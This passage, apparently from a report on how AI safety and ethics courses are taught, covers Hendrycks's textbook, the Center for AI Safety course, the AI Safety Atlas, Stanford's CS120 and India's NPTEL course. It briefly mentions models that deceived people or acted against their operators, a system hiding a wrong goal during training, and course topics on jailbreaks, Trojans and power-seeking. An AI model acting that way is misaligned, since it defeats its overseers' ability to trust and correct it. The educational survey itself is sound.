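Each w is one person's wellbeing, and γ (gamma) sets how much extra weight the worse-off receive. When γ is 0, the formula is a simple sum. As γ approaches 1, the formula ranks the projects in the same order as the product, and as γ becomes very large, it approaches the maximin rule. When γ is 0.5, the park still wins narrowly, by 15.08 to 15.03, but at 0.6 the education program is ahead. A small change in γ, which most residents would never hear about, could therefore decide what the town builds.

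The formula makes the choice explicit, which is better than a vague promise to balance efficiency and equality. But someone must still choose γ and decide how to measure Ana's wellbeing on the same scale as Ben's. Economists can estimate γ from people's behavior, but how much people care about the worse-off may differ from how much they should. Hendrycks writes that if he had to guess, he would choose a formula between the two extremes and base it on happiness or objective goods.

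Six pages after the original scores, Hendrycks misstates the lowest scores for two of the projects and concludes that maximin would choose the clinic. Teachers should check that passage before using this example.

### The moral parliament

The chapter's last main topic is how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Hendrycks imagines that Alex's friend Jordan is hiding from a murderer, who asks Alex where Jordan is. Alex is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing and strongly favors lying here. He is 30 percent confident in deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results and strongly opposes lying in this example. He is 10 percent confident in contractarianism, which bases morality on rules people would agree to and mildly favors lying.

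Alex could simply follow the theory he finds most likely, but that would ignore how strongly the others object. He could instead give each theory's verdict a number and multiply it by his confidence in the theory:

0.6 × 500 + 0.3 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 100 = 10

The total is positive, so Alex should lie. But if he moved one percentage point of confidence from utilitarianism to deontology, the total would be −5 and he should tell the truth. The numbers 500 and −1,000 are also guesses, and a theory that treats lying as infinitely bad would outweigh all the others.

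The moral parliament, which the 2022 course covered briefly, replaces these numbers with negotiation. Alex imagines 100 delegates, of whom 60 are utilitarians, 30 deontologists and 10 contractarians. Under majority rule, the utilitarians would always win and have no reason to compromise. Hendrycks therefore recommends giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. If nobody changes sides, Alex has a 70 percent chance of lying and a 30 percent chance of telling the truth.

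The lottery is meant to make delegates look for something better, because even a large majority risks losing, though leaving a friend's life to chance looks hard to defend. They might agree, for example, that Alex should withhold the information without lying. If the deontologists persuaded the contractarians instead, the chance of lying would fall to 60 percent. A person imagining the debate can't easily tell which of these would happen and may favor the result they already wanted.

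AI systems could act as the delegates, and the seats could go to groups of people instead of theories. For a decision on public transport, the delegates might represent residents, commuters and environmental groups. A transcript would let people check how the system reached its decision. It would still matter who chose the groups and the number of seats.

Students may find these pages difficult because the printed chapter gives each moral theory only about a paragraph. Hendrycks includes a fuller introduction in an appendix to the online edition, and teachers should assign that appendix to beginners first.

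### What is missing

Hendrycks writes in the introduction that many present harms are "already well-addressed by others", including harmful malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage. He says he has left these out and chosen to concentrate on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible dangers from advanced systems.

He doesn't mention labor, surveillance or copyright in that list. Those three topics, along with privacy and the environment, have no section in the table of contents and no heading in the index. All five do appear in the book, usually as examples of something else.

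| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Privacy | An example about a phone app's location settings, and a remark about the limits of training on human feedback |
| Labor | Passages on automation, unemployment and wages |
| Surveillance | Companies' profiling of customers, as an example of unequal information |
| Copyright | A paragraph on who owns what an AI system produces |
| Environment | A paragraph on energy use and emissions, as an example of costs that fall on other people |

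The textbook therefore covers work better than its index suggests, at least as an economic question. It covers privacy much less. Chapter 6 gives two full pages to the possible wellbeing of digital minds but has no section on how companies should handle personal data.

In the introduction, Hendrycks lists bias among the subjects of the chapter on Single-Agent Safety, but that chapter has no section on bias and its opening summary doesn't mention it. The index entry for bias points to chapter 6 instead. Single-Agent Safety does include the healthcare program that underestimated black patients' needs, as an example of proxy gaming, and a short passage on why courts should not rely on opaque software. These would give a teacher little material for a class on bias.

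### Whether the selection is reasonable

There is a fair case for these choices. The book has almost 500 pages of main text, and teachers can find other books on present harms, such as *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, which chapter 6 recommends. Few textbooks covered catastrophic risk when this one appeared, so a chapter on privacy might have added less than one on competition between AI developers. Concentrating on dangers that societies are unprepared for also makes sense if some of them would be irreversible.

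But "well-addressed" can mean that researchers have written a lot about a problem without solving it. Students who will build these systems still need to learn about privacy, however many books already cover it. The publisher recommends this textbook for courses on AI ethics and the effects of AI on society, and students on those courses may not read another.

The existence of other books does not explain the selection well either, since fairness also has a large literature and gets 11 pages. The subjects of chapter 6 are all things that someone could propose as goals for an AI system. A developer can tell a system to be fair or to increase wellbeing, for example. The chapter gives little space to questions about the developer's own conduct, such as whether the developer should have collected the training data.

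Separating present harms from future ones also hides some connections between them. For example, the customer profiles that raise privacy concerns today could help a more capable system manipulate people. The book draws this kind of connection very well in its healthcare program example, and a few more examples would have taken little space.

The selection of topics is reasonable for a course on catastrophic risk, and chapter 6 gives students more ethics than they would probably get otherwise. The book would leave large gaps if it were the only text for a general course on AI ethics.

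### Reviews

Few published reviews exist to compare with this assessment, and no academic journal appears to have reviewed the book at length. The printed edition opens with three endorsements, which publishers choose to help sell a book. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praises its treatment of technical and coordination problems, and David Krueger of Cambridge calls it a "must-read" on AI risk. Boaz Barak of Harvard considers it the most comprehensive case that AI poses catastrophic risks, and worth reading even for those who disagree with some of the arguments. None of the three mentions fairness or machine ethics.

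## Who has taught from the textbooks since 2024

CRC Press aimed Hendrycks's textbook at upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates, but most people known to have studied it did so outside a university.

The strongest evidence that a textbook is in use is a syllabus that assigns it, because this shows that a teacher planned to have students read it. If a syllabus only resembles the book, the teacher may have borrowed from it, or both may have drawn on the same ideas. A list of recommended resources shows that someone thought the book worth reading, an endorsement shows that an expert liked it, and a library holding shows only that readers can get a copy. Of these, only an assigned reading counts as adoption, meaning documented use in teaching. A course run by the book's own publisher or author also counts, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would choose the book.

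### The Center for AI Safety's own course

The largest known user of the book is the Center for AI Safety, which teaches a free online course of the same name. Participants in the first version spent nine weeks reading, watching lectures and meeting in small groups with a facilitator, then had four weeks for a personal project, such as a short piece of research. The course took about five hours a week and, unlike Introduction to ML Safety, required no technical background.

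| Cohort | Dates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| First | July to October 2024 | 240 |
| Spring 2025 | February 19 to May 9, 2025 | Not announced separately |
| Summer 2025 | June 23 to September 14, 2025 | Not announced separately |
| Winter 2025 | November 3, 2025 to February 1, 2026 | Not announced separately |

The figure of 240 comes from the Center for AI Safety's review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024). It is more than twice the combined number of participants in the two 2023 runs of Introduction to ML Safety. The Center for AI Safety shortened the course to 12 weeks for spring 2025.

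By June 27, 2025, the Center had taught more than 500 students, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a message from the course's organizers to a mailing list about AI ethics and safety. Subtracting the first cohort leaves more than 260. They may all have taken the spring course, but the total could also include people who had just begun the summer course, which had started four days earlier. The total does not include the winter cohort.

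None of these announcements includes the number of students who finished. The Center presumably knows it, since it awards a certificate for completion. Without that number, readers can't tell whether this course kept a larger share of its students than ML Safety Scholars, which lost about 40 percent of its own.

The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists eight participant projects from the spring and summer 2025 cohorts, five as the best and three as honorable mentions. Two concern attacks on AI systems. Marshall Jiang studied how the Gauss-Newton method, a mathematical technique for fitting models, holds up under adversarial attack. Sachit Malik proposed a way to detect attackers who take over the sequence of steps in a system of several AI agents.

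Three others are about policy: how to help insiders make AI safer, whether China will centralize its computing power, and the option of not building AGI at all. The remaining three cover how far to trust benchmark scores, whether AI systems can reason, and how well current models make ethical decisions over long simulated scenarios. The last, by Niall Dalton, is on machine ethics and is the only one with "ethics" in its title. Judging by the titles, none of the eight is about fairness, privacy or another present harm.

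That roughly matches the balance of the textbook. But the Center picked these projects, and eight out of several hundred students is a tiny sample. The projects are also poor evidence of what the course taught. A beginner could not learn enough mathematics from the textbook to study the Gauss-Newton method, so Jiang probably had that background already.

### Recruiting political scientists

The Center also looked for students in particular professions. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, a message to the European Political Science Association's mailing list, Edson (2025) invited academics and professionals to join the summer cohort. Edson argued that military and economic uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries, and that people who study international relations could help shape the rules. In October, a week before applications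 closed, Edson sent a similar invitation for the winter cohort.

Political scientists are a sensible audience for this book. Hendrycks borrows structural realism and bargaining theory from their field, so they would already know some of the hardest material in the later chapters and could concentrate on how AI works. They are also better able than most readers to notice where the comparison between countries and AI systems fails.

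However, the messages were invitations to take the course, not to teach it. A lecturer who enjoyed it might later assign a chapter, but neither message includes figures for how many political scientists had joined an earlier cohort or how many of them had then used the book with their own students.

The Center has made the book easy to teach from. Smith offered educators lecture slides and other materials, along with free text and audio editions. Only Nathan Lambert replied on the mailing list, and he recommended his own free book on training models with human feedback.

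### The Coursera version

In October 2026, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced a free introductory course on the online class website Coursera. The course, "Introduction to AI Safety", abridges the book *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* but leaves "Ethics, and Society" out of its title.

The three modules, on AI's abilities, the major risks and governance, correspond most closely to chapters 2, 1 and 8 of the textbook, respectively. Those chapters make up a third of the book's pages. Safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems have no modules of their own, though a lesson on risks could include any of them.

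Ethics has lost the most coverage. On the book's home page, Hendrycks lists the key topics of the wider course, and the list includes something from every chapter except Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics. It therefore omits fairness, wellbeing and what to do when moral theories disagree, all of which the book discusses. The three modules of the Coursera version may still touch on these subjects, but the published outline includes no time for ethics, so on that evidence the Coursera version does not qualify as a joint course.

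The home page gives no enrolment figure. Even a large one so soon after the launch would be weak evidence that many people were following the course, since people can sign up for a free online course without watching any lectures.

### Use by other teachers

The clearest sign of use outside the Center comes from AISIG, an AI safety group for students in Groningen, the Netherlands. After teaching AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students over two years, the group announced in *Courses* that it would switch to the Center's new course in 2024–25. It wanted a program that covered malicious use, accidents, and overreliance on AI as well as loss of control.

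AISIG planned two versions, because most of its students had either a technical or a legal background. The technical version had extra sessions on complex systems, adversarial attacks and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behavior). The governance version added case studies of regulation and its effects on society. Both required two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week, followed by a project.

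This is good evidence that the textbook's course could replace the older reading group, at least for one set of organizers. It is weaker evidence of use at a university, because AISIG states that the University of Groningen neither offers the course nor has any connection with it. The announcement also describes a plan and doesn't report how many students came or what they thought.

No publicly available university syllabus from 2025 or 2026 is known to assign the textbook. Some courses may still use it, since many universities show their reading lists only to enrolled students, and a lecturer can use the free slides or a single chapter without mentioning it in a course description.

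### The Hong Kong course that resembles the book

The closest known match is *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence*, a general education course at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) taught by Professor S.D. Goldstein, a philosopher. The course is an introduction to AI safety, despite its broad title, and begins from the claim that rapid progress in AI could be catastrophic for humanity. It has 24 hours of lectures and 12 of tutorials, and students write issue papers, a case analysis and a design proposal instead of taking an exam.

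By the end of the course, students should be able to discuss catastrophic risks, understand alignment, explain proposals for governing AI, and show competence in "safety engineering and complex systems". Chapters 4 and 5 of Hendrycks's book cover those last two subjects. One group of readings is headed "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics", the title of chapter 6.

The three readings under that heading also follow the chapter's topics. One introduces moral uncertainty, the problem the moral parliament is meant to solve. Another argues that when people give AI systems conflicting feedback, developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The third is "Machine Bias", the 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica that started the argument over COMPAS.

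But the textbook is not among the 11 required readings. Students read an encyclopedia article on risk, a chapter by Stuart Russell on alignment, and reports from AI developers about models that deceived people or acted against their operators. For catastrophic risk, they read two philosophy papers, one of which Goldstein co-wrote.

Whoever designed the course probably knew the book. The identical heading is hard to explain as a coincidence, especially since the course also pairs safety engineering with complex systems, which is unusual in a course taught by a philosopher. Any one of these similarities could still be a coincidence, because "safety engineering" is an old term and many AI ethics courses discuss COMPAS.

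Gaps in the reading list may offer a further clue. Students are supposed to become competent in safety engineering and complex systems, but no required reading is mainly about either. The lectures must supply that material, and Hendrycks's book would be an obvious source, as would other books on engineering accidents. The course description alone suggests only that the textbook probably influenced the course, not that the course adopted it. A credit on the lecture slides would settle the question.

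The HKU course also covers different material from the book. Students read ProPublica's original investigation, which the textbook only summarizes, and an AI Now Institute report on the power of technology companies. The course description does not mention attacks on models or how models perform in unfamiliar conditions. The course combines ethics with catastrophic risk but does not clearly teach robustness, so it falls short of being a joint course.

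Bookshare, an online library for people who have difficulty reading print, added Hendrycks's textbook on December 31, 2024, and the Directory of Open Access Books also lists it. Smith mentioned endorsements by Yoshua Bengio and Boaz Barak when recommending the book to educators. These listings and endorsements suggest interest in the book but don't show that a teacher has used it.

### The AI Safety Atlas

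*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), the textbook's main free competitor, has better evidence of university use. It is an online textbook written for the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), with nine chapters: Capabilities, Risks, Strategies, Governance, Evaluations, Specification, Generalization, Scalable Oversight and Interpretability.

Grey and colleagues divide the risks of AI into three groups. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Misalignment is when an AI system fails in a way nobody intended. Systemic risks arise when AI interacts with other complex systems. The Strategies chapter groups the remedies the same way. For example, developers can limit misuse by monitoring how people use their models, while better governance and safety culture are meant to reduce systemic risks.

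This arrangement is tidier than Hendrycks's, whose four sources of catastrophe match his later chapters imperfectly. The main difference is that Hendrycks treats a race between developers as a source of catastrophe in its own right, while the Atlas treats it as a pressure that makes all three groups of risks worse. The Atlas's approach seems more accurate, because a race does harm by making an accident or misuse more likely. But the Atlas has no counterpart to Hendrycks's 84 pages on why competitors fail to cooperate, so its readers learn less about how to stop a race.

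The Atlas spends more time than Hendrycks's textbook on current research into AI models. In an appeal for donations on Manifund, a charity funding website, the Atlas team pointed out that it gives whole chapters to evaluations and interpretability, which Hendrycks covers within a single section. The team also complained that the textbook puts alignment and robustness together in one section, but each has its own.

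The Generalization chapter also adds material that the 2022 course lacked. It uses experiments to distinguish the two kinds of failure in the mouse example, losing an ability and pursuing the wrong goal, and then discusses how a capable system might learn to hide a wrong goal during training.

### Who uses the Atlas

CeSIA's published figures come from a few large programs.

| Program | Students reported | Type of program |
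|---|---|---|
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | About 100 a year | University course |
| UBC Vancouver | 30 to 50 per cohort | Course and reading group run by a campus group |
| ML4Good | 250 a year | Short intensive bootcamps |
| AI Safety Collab | More than 300 in the second quarter of 2025 | Local discussion groups |

The two French schools provide the strongest evidence of adoption. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* describes a course in MVA, a French master's program in mathematics and machine learning. The course was based on the Atlas and consisted of seven two-hour sessions and a project. CeSIA lists two completed runs. Hendrycks's book still has no documented adoption in a degree program.

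Jeanne Salle, who teaches AI safety at ENS Ulm, co-wrote the Atlas, so the course is not an independent adoption. It resembles the Center for AI Safety's use of its own textbook, except that the students are enrolled in a university program. Camille Berger, who helped lead the seminar at ENS while the team was still writing the Atlas, commented on the appeal that the textbook's discussion guide "did most of the heavy-lifting". Berger also liked that the team could update the text quickly online.

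The University of British Columbia (UBC) is a less certain case. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* names UBC among universities bringing the material into "formal curricula". But its list of courses attributes the UBC programs to UBC Vancouver AI Safety, a campus group, and one of these programs was a seven-week reading group. Nothing on the list shows that UBC students received academic credit. Josh Thorsteinson, who helped organize the UBC course, called the Atlas the right choice for it. The Atlas thanks him in its acknowledgments.

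CeSIA's *IMPACT* reports about 150 university students a year across the French schools and UBC. Without UBC, the total is about 100.

Some of the larger figures may also include people who never read the Atlas. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign Ups Open* offered local groups either a technical course that used the Atlas or a governance course that used BlueDot Impact's materials. If earlier rounds offered the same choice, only some of their students should count toward the Atlas's total. About 63 percent of participants in the earlier rounds finished, close to the 61 percent who graduated from ML Safety Scholars, although that program paid its students and took far more time.

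The Atlas team asks readers to rate each chapter, and so has more feedback than the Center has published about its textbook. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7, according to the appeal on Manifund. Students wanted clearer connections between ideas. The ratings help the team decide what to rewrite, but they measure readers' opinions, including how well readers think they understood a chapter, which a test could check.

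Alejandro Acelas, who planned to use part of the Atlas at a bootcamp, was more critical. He watched a talk based on its chapter on risks and found it clear, but thought it left out important caveats about two studies of biological threats. In one study, language models gave students plans with errors that would have made the plans fail. Acelas still preferred including the talk to leaving it out, as long as participants also heard other views of AI's future.

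### Whether the Atlas is a joint textbook

The Atlas comes closer to teaching robustness than its chapter titles suggest. The Generalization chapter covers how models behave outside the conditions they were trained in, and the Evaluations chapter includes tests of whether safeguards still work when a model or a person tries to defeat them. A teacher could reasonably count both chapters as robustness material.

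No chapter is about ethics, and the chapter summaries do not mention fairness, privacy or moral theory. The chapter on specification comes closest, because it is about how people can tell an AI system what they want. It covers technical methods, such as learning from human feedback or training a model to follow written principles. These methods leave open whose wishes or principles the system should follow, which is the question that begins Hendrycks's chapter on ethics.

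The Atlas is therefore a textbook on AI safety and governance, not a joint textbook. A teacher covering all three subjects would have to add readings on ethics, and a course like the one at ENS, with only 14 hours of class, would have to drop something to make room.

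## 2024 to 2026: university courses that join the subjects in their own way

Some university teachers taught ethics, robustness and catastrophic risk together using research papers and guest lectures instead of either textbook. Two examples are CS120 at Stanford University, which students attend in person, and Responsible and Safe AI Systems, a free online course from India that almost 12,000 people joined in 2024.

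### Stanford's CS120

Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Center for AI Safety (which is separate from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety), created CS120, "Introduction to AI Safety". Stanford (2024) described the course as a mainly technical one on making AI systems "reliable, ethical, and aligned", with some discussion of effects on society and future risks.

In autumn 2024, the lectures roughly followed the order in which a developer might build a model. The first few were about expressing human preferences as a reward that a model can learn from. Lectures on training data and attacks came next, then several on understanding and testing a model's behavior. The last was on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. For example, a manager who can't read a long program written by one model might ask a second model to look for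 faults in it, then judge only the faults it reports. As in Introduction to ML Safety, the material on advanced AI came mostly at the end.

Guests gave six of the 19 sessions. Two of the guests covered safety in the older, engineering sense. Robert Moss lectured on making a series of decisions in safety-critical applications, and Sydney Katz lectured on validation, which means checking that a system does what it should before people rely on it. Another guest, Jared Moore, gave the only session with "ethics" in its title.

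Stanford (2025) kept the course description for the next autumn but changed many sessions. It replaced Moore's lecture with a guest lecture on social choice theory, which the Hong Kong course's readings also covered, and one by two OpenAI employees on AI and mental health. AI's effect on mental health, a present harm, had no lecture in the 2022 course and no chapter in Hendrycks's textbook. The 2025 course also had a second session on attacks, given by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had co-written the 2021 research agenda behind Introduction to ML Safety.

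CS120 cut governance from a full session to half of one. Lamparth and three colleagues had already taught a separate governance course at Stanford in winter 2025. It had a class on copyright and training data, one on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and one on how AI systems favor Western values. Its final class included arguments for and against AI being an existential risk. A student who took both courses would learn much more law and policy than CS120 alone can cover.

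CS120 also connects ethics to catastrophic risk in its statement on diversity. The instructors pointed out that white men in high-income countries had written much of the recent work on existential risk. They said they had chosen readings from a wider range of scholars, and asked students to consider how an author's social and economic position shapes their views. This could help students notice threats that the usual authors overlook, but an author's background is not evidence for or against a conclusion.

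CS120 students took weekly quizzes on the lectures and required readings, so they had to keep up with every subject, which participants in the summer 2023 run of Introduction to ML Safety did not have to do. The final project counted for a third of the grade and could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations.

### How CS120 divides its time

The table below assigns each session to one subject based on its title and the course description. It includes the optional technical recap but leaves out two optional project-work sessions from 2025.

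| Subject | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and present harms | **4:** impact of data; safety needs today; multivalue alignment and AI ethics; anthropomorphizing AI | **4:** impact of data; safety needs today; social choice; mental health |
| Robustness and reliability | **3:** robustness and adversaries; safety-critical decisions; validation | **4:** validation; red teaming and attacks; formal methods and safe human-AI interaction; jailbreaks |
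| Catastrophic risk | **2:** what intelligence is and whether it wants anything; scalable oversight | **2:** the same two topics |
| Other | **10:** introduction; technical recap; human preferences (two); efficient alignment; interpretability (two); governance; attributing model behavior; unnamed guest | **8:** introduction; technical recap; human preferences (two); interpretability; evaluation and governance; science of model behavior; guest with no announced topic |
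| Total | **19** | **18** |

Alignment is the hardest topic to classify. A lecture on human preferences could be about ethics, if it covers whose preferences matter, or about catastrophic risk, if it covers what a powerful system would do with the wrong goal. It could also be purely technical. Counting all three alignment sessions of 2024 as catastrophic risk would raise that subject's total from two to five, while counting them as ethics would raise the ethics total from four to seven.

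Interpretability is in the last group for a similar reason. The 2024 course had one lecture on examining a model's inner workings and another on "black box" models, where researchers can only change the inputs and compare the outputs. To test a loan program for unfairness, someone could change an applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes. Researchers might use the same method to find what triggers a dangerous behavior.

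The ethics total also depends on counting sessions generously. No session in either year has fairness or privacy in its title. The lecture on data counts as ethics because the course description mentions "fairness and data limitations", and the one on safety needs today counts because it seems to be about current problems. On a strict reading, Moore's lecture was the only one in 2024 that was clearly about ethics, and the session on mental health was the clearest case in 2025.

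Neither of the two sessions under catastrophic risk has "risk" in its title. The session on scalable oversight belongs there because supervision matters most when a system is more capable than its supervisors, though it is also useful for checking ordinary software. The other session, "Electric Sheep: What Is Intelligence and Does It Want?", seems to be about whether an AI system could have goals of its own. In 2025 it became an optional recorded lecture. These sessions qualify CS120 as a joint course, but a teacher who regards oversight as a purely technical topic could reasonably disagree.

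### The NPTEL course

India's National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL) offers free online courses from leading engineering institutes. Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar (2024), computer scientists at institutes in Hyderabad and Madras, set out a 12-week plan for one of these courses, *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*. The course is open to anyone, and some knowledge of machine learning is helpful but not required.

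Students study both kinds of risk in the first two weeks. The "imminent" risks are toxic language, bias, adversarial examples and goal misspecification (rewarding a system for the wrong thing, as in the boat-racing game). The "long-term" risks are misuse, rogue AGI and misgeneralization (learning a goal that stops matching the intended one in new conditions, as the simulated mouse did).

Teaching the lists together helps students see that some long-term risks are larger versions of current problems. But the division between current and long-term risks is unreliable, since people already misuse AI to commit fraud and the mouse experiment shows misgeneralization in a very simple system. A teacher using this plan would do better to sort the risks by cause and then discuss how severe each one is now and could become.

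The same two weeks cover attacks on image classifiers, language models and "superhuman" Go programs. Researchers had found that a Go program stronger than any human champion could lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses, and that people could learn to beat it the same way. The example connects robustness with worries about advanced AI because it shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail in ways no competent person would.

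Weeks 3 and 4 begin with Trojans and what they imply for current and future safety. Most of the remaining topics are ways to look inside a model, which is a sensible order because ordinary tests rarely reveal a Trojan. One is representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering patterns in its internal activity. The plan also includes criticisms of transparency research, soon after students learn the methods.

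The next two weeks cover only privacy and fairness. This is one of the clearest differences from Hendrycks's textbook, which has no section on privacy.

Weeks 7 and 8 cover the widest range of topics. Students learn tools for measuring bias and explaining a model's decisions, then study the future of work and regulation, including India's data protection act and the European Union's AI Act. They then turn to what AGI is, when it might arrive and why it might seek power or deceive people. These subjects are difficult to teach together, and nothing in the published plan connects data protection law to power-seeking. The course could link them by asking whether an auditor checking that a company obeys the law could also detect a model that was hiding its goals.

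The last four weeks are more practical. Kumaraguru and colleagues planned lessons on responsible AI in law, health care and education, followed by panel discussions, an interview and a recorded discussion of research papers.

The plan gives topics for each pair of weeks but no daily schedule, so the half-week divisions in the next table are estimates.

| Weeks | Main topics | Ethics and present harms | Robustness and reliability | Catastrophic risk | Other |
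|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Imminent and long-term risks; principles; attacks; technical background | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 3–4 | Trojans; transparency | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| 5–6 | Privacy and fairness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 | Measurement tools; regulation; AGI; power-seeking | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 9–10 | Law, health care, education and policy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–12 | Panels, interview and paper discussion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
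| **Total** | | **5** | **1** | **1½** | **4½** |

Weeks 9 and 10 are the hardest to classify. A lesson on AI in health care might be about patients' consent, which is ethics, or about a diagnostic program that fails at a new hospital, which is robustness. If half of that time counted as robustness, ethics would fall to four weeks and robustness would rise to two. The regulation topic could count as ethics, since much of it concerns privacy. The panels in the final two weeks could be about any of the three subjects.

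Ethics takes up about 42 percent of the NPTEL course and just over 20 percent of CS120. Robustness takes up about 8 percent of the NPTEL course, compared with 16 percent of CS120 in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. The two courses differ least on catastrophic risk, which takes up about an eighth of the NPTEL course and a ninth of CS120. Hendrycks, by contrast, organized his textbook around it.

### What counting sessions leaves out

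Counting sessions by subject works best when each session covers only one, but the sessions that combine subjects are the main reason to have a joint course. For example, the NPTEL lesson on what Trojans mean for future systems counts as robustness here, though a student might remember it mainly as an argument about catastrophic risk. Two courses could have the same totals even if one teacher explained such connections every week and the other never did.

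Lecture titles are also a poor guide to how deeply a course covers a subject. CS120's 2024 lecture on adversaries and its guest lecture on ethics each count as one session, whatever readings or quizzes they required. A student who did the final project on fairness would do far more work on ethics than the schedule indicates.

Grading rules, like the timetable, can affect whether students study catastrophic risk. In the NPTEL course, the best eight of 12 assignments counted for 25 percent of the final score. If there was one assignment a week, a student could skip those for weeks 1, 2, 7 and 8, which contain all the course's time on catastrophic risk, and still get full marks for assignments. Only the exam, which counted for the other 75 percent, could ensure that students had studied that material.

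### How many people took the NPTEL course

Kumaraguru and colleagues enrolled 11,880 learners in 2024, while the Center for AI Safety had taught a little over 500 people with Hendrycks's textbook by the middle of 2025. Of the Indian learners, 5,114 (43 percent) registered for the in-person exam, which cost 1,000 rupees.

This is an unusually high share. Careers360, an Indian education website, reported that fewer than 10 percent of people who enroll in NPTEL courses register for an exam, and that about 57 percent of those who register earn a certificate. If the 2024 course had matched that 57 percent rate, about 2,900 people would have passed.

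The only public number for 2025 appears to come from course certificates. A certificate for NPTEL's *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2025) carries the figure 5,335, and so does a second NPTEL certificate issued to a different person. The figure therefore refers to the course, and is probably the number of people who earned a certificate. If so, more people passed in 2025 than registered for the exam in 2024. At NPTEL's usual rate, 5,335 certificates would mean about 9,400 registrations. There appear to be no public figures for 2026.

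College credit may explain why so many people take the exam. Siddaganga Institute of Technology, an engineering college in the Indian state of Karnataka, lets final-year students take some electives through NPTEL. Its *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026), for the degree in AI and machine learning, lists ten online electives, including Responsible and Safe AI Systems. Its *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIDS* (2026), for the degree in AI and data science, lists the same ten.

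These listings are part of the rules for a degree, which makes them better evidence of a place in university teaching than anything known about Hendrycks's textbook. They don't show how many SIT students chose the course, and the same list includes "Ethical Hacking" and "Large Language Models", which students looking for software jobs might prefer.

To earn a certificate, students needed at least 40 percent on both the assignments and the exam. Passing therefore shows some knowledge of the course as a whole, which most programs in this history cannot document. But a student could reach 40 percent by knowing the material on privacy and fairness well and the material on power-seeking hardly at all. Scores for each topic would show whether joint teaching had worked, and the course's staff could calculate them from its thousands of exam papers.

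### More depth on fewer subjects

Other university courses combine two of the subjects and barely touch the third. Fioretto's graduate seminar at the University of Virginia leaves out most of catastrophic risk, which lets it cover ethics and robustness in more depth. After five introductory classes in spring 2025, groups of students led 20 sessions on about 80 papers: six sessions on fairness, six on safety, six on privacy and two on evaluation. Two sessions dealt with adversarial robustness, and others with poisoned training data, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in a model's input. CS120, by comparison, had one lecture with adversaries in its title in autumn 2024.

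In this seminar, "safety" mostly means robustness. The only class on alignment was the first introductory one, and Fioretto also limited alignment to the introduction in 2024. The seminar therefore joins ethics and robustness but is not a joint course in the sense used here.

Privacy benefits most from the extra time. Three sessions covered differential privacy, a way to publish results from a dataset while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one person's record is missing from D′. A program M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

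P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so including a person's record can make any result at most 11 percent more likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person was in the data. Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more of it.

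Adding noise to protect privacy can make a system less fair. Suppose a hospital changes each patient count it publishes by about 5, up or down. A count of 1,000 is still accurate to within half a percent, but a count of 10 could be wrong by half. Results for small groups are therefore less reliable, and this can also happen when developers train a model with differential privacy. Fioretto gave a whole session to the relationship between privacy and fairness, which would be hard to fit into a ten-week course that covers all three subjects.

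The seminar also divided the work so that most students covered more than one topic. Four of the seven groups each led one session on fairness, one on safety and one on privacy. But the seminar was for graduate students with a good background in machine learning, statistics and optimization, so few people in the NPTEL course could have followed it.

The University of Ottawa's *CSI5195/ELG5295 Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats AI safety as part of ethics, alongside fairness, robustness, privacy and interpretability. Stanford's CS120 covers almost the same topics but treats ethics as part of safety. The Ottawa seminar has no textbook because the field changes quickly, so students discuss papers instead. This keeps the course current but leaves them without a single account of how the topics fit together.

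The Ottawa course is meant to give students a technical foundation for "complying with AI ethics". That is useful for an engineer who has to meet a fairness standard, but it assumes that someone else has already chosen the standard. The choice matters because common standards can conflict, as the example with two groups of defendants showed. It is also unclear from the description whether "AI safety" includes catastrophic risk, so there isn't enough evidence to call this a joint course.

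A course can also include ethics in a much narrower sense. The AI safety course in *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) covers machine ethics, alignment, monitoring and reliability, which is close to Hendrycks's 2022 selection. The course description defines machine ethics and alignment as making AI systems "moral and beneficial". A student could learn a good deal about both topics without studying how a company should treat the people whose data it uses.

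### Stamos's four kinds of problem

Alex Stamos teaches a Stanford course on trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse on online platforms. One lecture, *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), divides AI safety into four kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Cause of the harm | Example | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
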